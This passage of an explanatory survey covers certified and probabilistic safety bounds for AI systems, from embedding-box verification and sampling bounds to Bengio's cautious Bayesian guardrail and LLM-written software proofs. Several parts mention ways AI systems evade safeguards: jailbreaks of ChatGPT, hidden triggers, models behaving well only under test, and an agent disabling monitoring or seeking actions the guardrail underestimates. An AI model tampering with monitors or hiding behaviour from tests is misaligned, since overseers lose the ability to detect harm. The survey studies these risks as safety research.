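### Boxes around sentence embeddings

Another approach tries to cover rephrasing. It is the basis of safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence variants from the 2025 verifier competition. One of its two classifiers has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe the method:

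1. Take a sentence, such as "Are you a robot?", and generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing.
2. Convert each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. In safeNLP the list has 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. Prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

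The last step is easy for a good verifier because the classifier has only 128 ReLU units. That is why α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes in the competition within the 20 seconds that Kaulen and colleagues allowed for each. It is much harder to show what a proof about a box implies about language, a problem that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap.

A box contains infinitely many points, but usually only a tiny fraction of them are embeddings of real sentences. A small box around one sentence may contain no other sentence, in which case the proof adds nothing to running the classifier once on that sentence. Larger boxes contain more sentences but are harder to verify. Boxes fitted to a set of variants contained more sentences and were easier to verify than boxes of a fixed size around single sentences.

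Even a fitted box can omit a real paraphrase. Suppose someone builds the box from 39 variants and then generates a 40th in the same way. For any one of the 30 numbers, the new variant has a 2-in-40 (5%) chance of being the highest or lowest of the 40, and so falling outside the box. If the numbers were independent, the chance of it falling inside for all 30 would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The numbers in real embeddings are not independent, and a user's own wording may differ more from the variants than the variants differ from each other.

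The box may also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning. In one example, a user said they liked chatting to humans and asked whether the chatbot was one. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence's embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

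safeNLP's guarantee is about the numbers another network computes from a text, whereas erase-and-check's is about the text itself. safeNLP's proof covers a paraphrase only if its numbers fall inside the box. An engineer can check this for any given sentence but can't list all the paraphrases in advance.

### Sampling a model's answers

One can bound how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling its answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, begin with one fixed prompt. They draw answers at random, have a classifier or a person judge them, and compute confidence bounds on the harmful share. These bounds apply only to that prompt and the sampling settings used. In one of their examples, no harmful answers appeared at a low randomness setting, and four appeared at a higher one.

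They also compute a lower bound on the probability of harm that holds with certainty. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so one can calculate the exact probability of any given answer. The total probability of the distinct harmful answers found so far cannot exceed the true probability of harm. This bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

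*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing upper bound by tracking the total probability of the answers not yet explored. If the harmful answers found so far have a total probability of 12% and the harmless ones 70%, the remaining 18% could be either, so the probability of harm is between 12% and 30%. The paper calls a prompt risky if this probability is above 10%, so this prompt is risky whatever the unexplored answers contain.

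The evaluation used 300 randomly drawn prompts for each of three kinds of harm and covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives lower bounds, at 95% confidence, on the share of risky prompts.

| Harm | Share of prompts that are risky |
|---|---|
| Revealing a private e-mail address | at least 42% for every model |
| Writing insecure code | at least 27% for every model, 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
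| Toxic text | at least 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B and 83% for the other three |

Each prompt combines a request from a safety benchmark with one of 100 to 200 hostile sets of instructions, and every combination is equally likely, so these shares do not describe ordinary use. The bounds could be much too high or too low for another distribution of prompts.

The verdicts also depend on automated checks, such as a toxicity classifier, and cover answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows rapidly with answer length. Even with short answers, many prompts stay unresolved. On toxicity, Qwen3-4B had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 unresolved, so between 18% and 53% of the sample is risky. With sampling error included, the range for the whole distribution is roughly 14% to 58%.

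For Llama-3.3-70B on toxicity, the method settled 280 of the 300 prompts, compared with 34 for a sampler with the same computing budget. But the sampler's bounds for each prompt also had to hold with certainty, so it counted only the probabilities of the answers it had drawn. If a small chance of error is acceptable, two harmful answers in two draws are enough to show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is above 22%. Since the claim about the distribution is statistical anyway, certainty about each prompt may not be worth the computation it takes when harm is this common.

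Other recent methods assess the system as people use it. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the risk that a model with guardrails gives unsafe answers. It can also select guardrail settings that keep this risk below a target, correcting for having tested several settings.

Conversations make such bounds looser. If each answer is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before, then 20 answers are all safe with a probability of at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by grouping conversation states into modes and separately bounding the risk within and between them. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) instead samples whole conversations from a stated distribution and bounds the probability of a catastrophic answer. This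 avoids multiplying the bounds for single answers, but the result covers only conversations drawn from that distribution.

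## Proposals to bound the probability of harm from advanced AI

The bounds on language models in the previous section concern the text a model writes. An AI agent that can run programs, spend money or operate machines may do harm with an action that looks harmless as text, so a bound on harm has to account for the action's consequences. Two papers from 2024 propose ways to do this, though neither certifies an existing advanced system. One sets out the components such a guarantee would need, and the other gives a rule for blocking individual actions while the agent runs.

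### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. It should include every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen, as a relaxation does.
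- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide collectively how much risk to allow.
- The verifier produces evidence, open to checking by others, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu had simple versions of all three: the equations of motion, the ban on near-collisions and the backward search from possible collisions. An advanced AI system would need much more. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that the system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person. This requires a model that predicts whether an action will hurt someone, and formal definitions of harm and causation, which exist only as theoretical proposals. Since any single definition may be wrong, they suggest using several, or a probability distribution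 over them.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of an upper bound that becomes correct as computation grows. The estimate may be too low at any given moment, so it isn't a one-sided bound in the sense used so far.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue for using a world model mainly because tests are not enough. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trigger in a model that makes it misbehave and is cryptographically hard to find, or a model could recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues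 credit better theory with reducing the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

One of their examples overstates what testing can show. They write that a vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. By the zero-failure bound, such a run rules out only rates above three in a million miles at 95% confidence, and a vehicle that fails once in a million miles on average would complete the run without a failure 37% of the time. They do warn that even a correct inference may stop holding, for example if other drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them.

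A safety proof based on a world model still needs evidence from observation. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and the probability that the model omits something important is m. The overall probability of harm is then at most ε + m. If ε is one in a million and m is 1%, the bound is just over 1%, and reducing ε to one in a billion hardly changes it. The verifier can't calculate m, which depends on how well the model matches the world.

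One response is to use many world models, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on any one of them being right. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows this, and the second proposal turns it into a rule.

### Judging an action by the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a committee of wise people whose theories of the world fit the data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous may overrule that member, so the committee can instead adopt the highest estimate of the danger that any member gives, which is at least as high as the correct one.

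In practice some theories fit the data better than others. Bayesian inference gives each theory a prior weight, multiplies it by the probability that the theory assigned to the observed data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled weight is the theory's posterior. When the agent proposes an action, the rule works as follows:

1. Find the theories that are still plausible, given their posteriors.
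2. Compute the probability of harm that each of them predicts for the action.
3. Reject the action if the highest of these predictions exceeds a threshold.

This resembles the run-time shields for controllers, except that nobody has to know the true equations of motion in advance.

Suppose two theories remain. A mild theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.01. A severe theory has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.6. The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is

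0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069.

The cautious bound is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, an agent that uses the average may go ahead, but one that uses the cautious bound may not.

If the posteriors are right, averaging over them gives the best available estimate of the probability of harm, 6.9%. More caution is warranted because some harm can't be undone. A single harmful outcome would raise the posterior of the severe theory from 10% to 87%, so an averaging agent would learn to stop after its first accident. That is acceptable if the accident is a broken cup, but not if it is a catastrophe. The cautious agent avoids the accident but also gives up the chance to learn that the action is safe. One harmless outcome would reduce the severe theory's posterior to about 4%.

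### What the theorems guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove two results, which differ in their criteria for plausible theories. The simpler result assumes the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and the bound is the prediction of the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.009 and 0.06, so the bound is the severe theory's prediction, again 0.6.

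After enough observations, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, P. Let h be the true probability of harm, and let the theory chosen by the rule have posterior Q and predicted probability of harm g. The rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm, so Qg ≥ Ph. Since P ≥ Q, it follows that Pg ≥ Qg ≥ Ph, and therefore g ≥ h.

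The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and the bound can fail before that point. Suppose the true theory still has a posterior of only 0.02 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.98 and predicts harm with probability 0.05. Multiplying each posterior by its predicted probability of harm gives 0.018 for the true theory and 0.049 for the false one, so the rule uses the false theory. Its bound of 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.1, so the rule allows an action whose true probability of harm is 0.9.

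An acting agent's data are also not independent, because each action affects what the agent observes next. The general result does not assume independence. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (In this section α is a cut-off for plausibility, not the error probability of a statistical test.) The bound is the highest prediction among the theories kept. In the example, the severe theory is kept if α is 0.1 or less.

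Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at every time, because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δw is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the rule keeps the true theory among the plausible ones, and the highest prediction among them is at least as high as the true theory's.

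The user has to assume a minimum for w, because nobody knows which theory is true. If w is at least 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. If δ is instead one in a million, α must be below 0.00000001. Greater confidence therefore requires the rule to include more far-fetched theories, which can only raise the bound.

Both results fail if the true theory has no prior weight, and caution may not help then. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is biased towards tails. If the theories are that it lands heads 90% of the time and 10% of the time, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After a surplus of three heads, the system assigns a probability of more than 99.8% to the first theory, which is false. A later surplus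 of tails makes it equally confident in the other false theory, and these swings never end.

If a harm occurs whenever the next two tosses differ, its true probability is 50%, but both theories predict 18%, so even the highest prediction is much too low. No theory that people can write down will describe the world exactly. Bengio and colleagues note that in that case, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but in the coin example both theories are equally close and both underestimate the probability of harm.

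### Deaths and rewards in a simulated game

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has a random selection of ten possible features. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, and an option's average reward is the number of those features it has. The actual reward varies randomly around this average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the actual reward exceeds a limit, an explosion kills the agent and ends the game. The game also ends after 25 turns or when the guardrail rejects every option. The options with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

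The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and updates them after each reward. The table shows the results over 10,000 games, for thresholds up to 0.1.

| Basis for rejecting an action | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm, which a real agent would not know | near zero at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | generally higher than with the average |
| Average over all theories | none at low thresholds, many at higher ones | generally lower than with the true probability |
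| Highest plausible prediction, α near 0 | few, even at higher thresholds | low, because it rejects almost every action |
| Highest plausible prediction, middling α | similar to the average | similar to the average |
| Highest plausible prediction, α near 1 | many, because it rejects few actions | rises with the risk at first, then starts to fall at a threshold of 0.1 because the agent dies too early |
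| Prediction with the largest product | few, as with α near 0 | low, as with α near 0 |

The agent often died at a threshold of 0.1 even when the guardrail used the true probability, because the threshold applies to each action separately. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent dies in 93% of games. Keeping the risk for the whole game to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.0004. An agent that takes a million actions would need a threshold of about one in 100 million, and it could take an action only if the risk was below that under every plausible theory.

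The theorem guarantees little at the settings that let the agent act freely. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the bound may fail with a probability of up to 1,024α, and for α above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate run with randomly chosen actions, the bound held much more often than the theorem requires at large values of α, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When the true probability of harm was 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The guardrail allows an underestimated action only if the estimate is below the threshold, but a guardrail that is accurate mainly about safe actions gives little protection.

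### Whether more data reduce the caution

In the example with two theories, evidence can quickly make the cautious rule more permissive. Each time someone else takes the action without causing harm, the odds in favour of the severe theory fall by a factor of about 2.5. Six demonstrations reduce its posterior probability to less than 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor show the agent harmless behaviour in this way.

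This works only if the theories disagree about something that people can safely observe. A theory may agree with the true one on everything observed so far and predict disaster only for an action that nobody has tried. More data of the same kind will never count against it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even an arbitrarily large dataset may not rule out such theories, and they list limiting the excess caution they cause as an open problem. The problem is serious for advanced AI because much of its expected benefit comes from doing new things, such as designing a drug that no one has tested.

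A prior that favours simple theories gives less weight to elaborate theories that predict disaster, but also to the true theory if it is complicated. Suppose a theory that takes k bits to write down has a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still. Almost any reasonably short theory that fits the data would then count as plausible.

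Keeping unlikely theories helps when an agent might tamper with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the monitoring system records harm. The data can't separate them as long as the monitoring works. If the agent disabled the monitoring, the new data would favour the second theory, under which unrecorded harm doesn't count. With a small enough α, the rule very probably keeps both theories until the monitoring first fails. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as a harm.

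For a real agent, nobody could list all the theories or compute their posteriors exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and to search for a cautious theory, so the guardrail would itself be a learned system that needs a certificate. If such a network underestimates the risk, the rule will allow actions that it should reject, and an agent might learn to find those actions.

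The rule also needs data about what counts as harm. Developers need a process that provides this data, but they don't have to define harm formally. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that process to future work.

### Claims that certification is impossible

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying that an AI system is aligned (behaves as intended) over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. A tractable procedure is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal bases the argument on two theorems and presents them as independent barriers.

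The computational theorem relies on the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks and, for systems that can carry out any computation, on Rice's theorem. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited memory and precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

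The statistical theorem is about a verifier that can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 if the input x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs between 0 and 1, which means θ ≤ 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. A sound verifier that tests no input in that range can't tell them apart, so it has to reject both.

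Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system, including its parameter θ. The verifier can therefore compare θ with 0.05, a sound and complete check that takes one step. The theorem's proof tacitly assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by testing inputs. Even under that restriction, one test at x = 0.05 separates the two systems in the example and settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. Agarwal derives a larger gap by moving the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its tests.

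The conclusion still holds for ReLU networks unless P = NP, as the first section explained. If P equalled NP, a verifier that reads the weights could quickly settle any specification of the kind that Katz and colleagues studied, which contradicts Agarwal's claim that a separate statistical barrier would remain. The statistical theorem does apply to outside testers who can only query a model.

Agarwal also tested whether interval arithmetic could certify that a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units outputs at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but failed on boxes covering 64% or more. Its lower bound on the output over the whole region was 0.0002. Loose intervals are enough to explain this result, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theorem. An exact solver could probably determine whether such a small network has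 the property. The network was right at 95% of the points on a grid, so it is also unclear whether the property is true throughout the region.

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether a sufficiently expressive system's error rate is below a useful limit is coNP-complete. Yao also claims that safe systems make up at most 1/2^(2^m) of all possible systems, where m measures how expressive the system is. For m = 10, this upper limit is about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

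The fraction doesn't matter, because developers don't pick systems at random. There are 2^1024 ways to assign an output of 0 or 1 to every ten-bit input, and exactly one correctly reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd. A correct circuit is therefore as rare as Yao's safe systems, yet engineers can build one easily.

The hardness results have a similar limit. They imply that no fast method works for every network, but a developer needs to certify only one system and can design that system to be easy to verify. Certified training did this for image classifiers but made them less accurate. It is unknown whether anyone could build an advanced AI system this way without a similar loss of ability, and neither paper's theorems resolve this.

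Yao also argues that guarantees will become harder to obtain as systems become more capable, even if verification comes to require little computation. More capable systems can do more damage, so society will accept only a smaller probability of failure. They also get into situations that the existing specification does not cover.

### Cheaper proofs for ordinary software

Verifying ordinary programs became much easier in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the formal verification company Theorem, in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The researchers include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who also worked on the compact proofs for small transformers.

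Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to look for failures. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per entry point. No person could read that much, but the user only has to trust Rocq, as with the checkers for neural network proofs.

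The work also uncovered bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, running in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for the more widely used x86 processors, which are harder to model. This proof covers one program's complete run under Linux, and AI models helped produce it with guidance from human experts. Proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler.

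Such proofs are possible because people designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction does, so most of the world model is available before the proof begins. The fuzz tests also supplied much of the specification, since their developers had already decided what to test and what counted as a failure. Nobody has a comparable description of how people, markets or ecosystems respond to an AI agent's actions. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model of these responses, but not that the model is accurate.

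Even for software, the specification can leave out what matters. A theorem about a compression library, quoted on the blog kirancodes.me, states that compressing any data of less than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. The theorem doesn't cover what the library does with a damaged file or one written by an attacker. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write the specification first, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

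Making proofs easier to produce could still help secure the ordinary code around an AI agent, such as the program that limits its access to the internet. Developers might prove that no action runs unless the guardrail estimates the probability of harm to be below 0.1. That would rule out a coding error that lets the agent bypass the guardrail. But the proof would still hold if the guardrail estimated the probability at 0.01 when it was actually 0.6.
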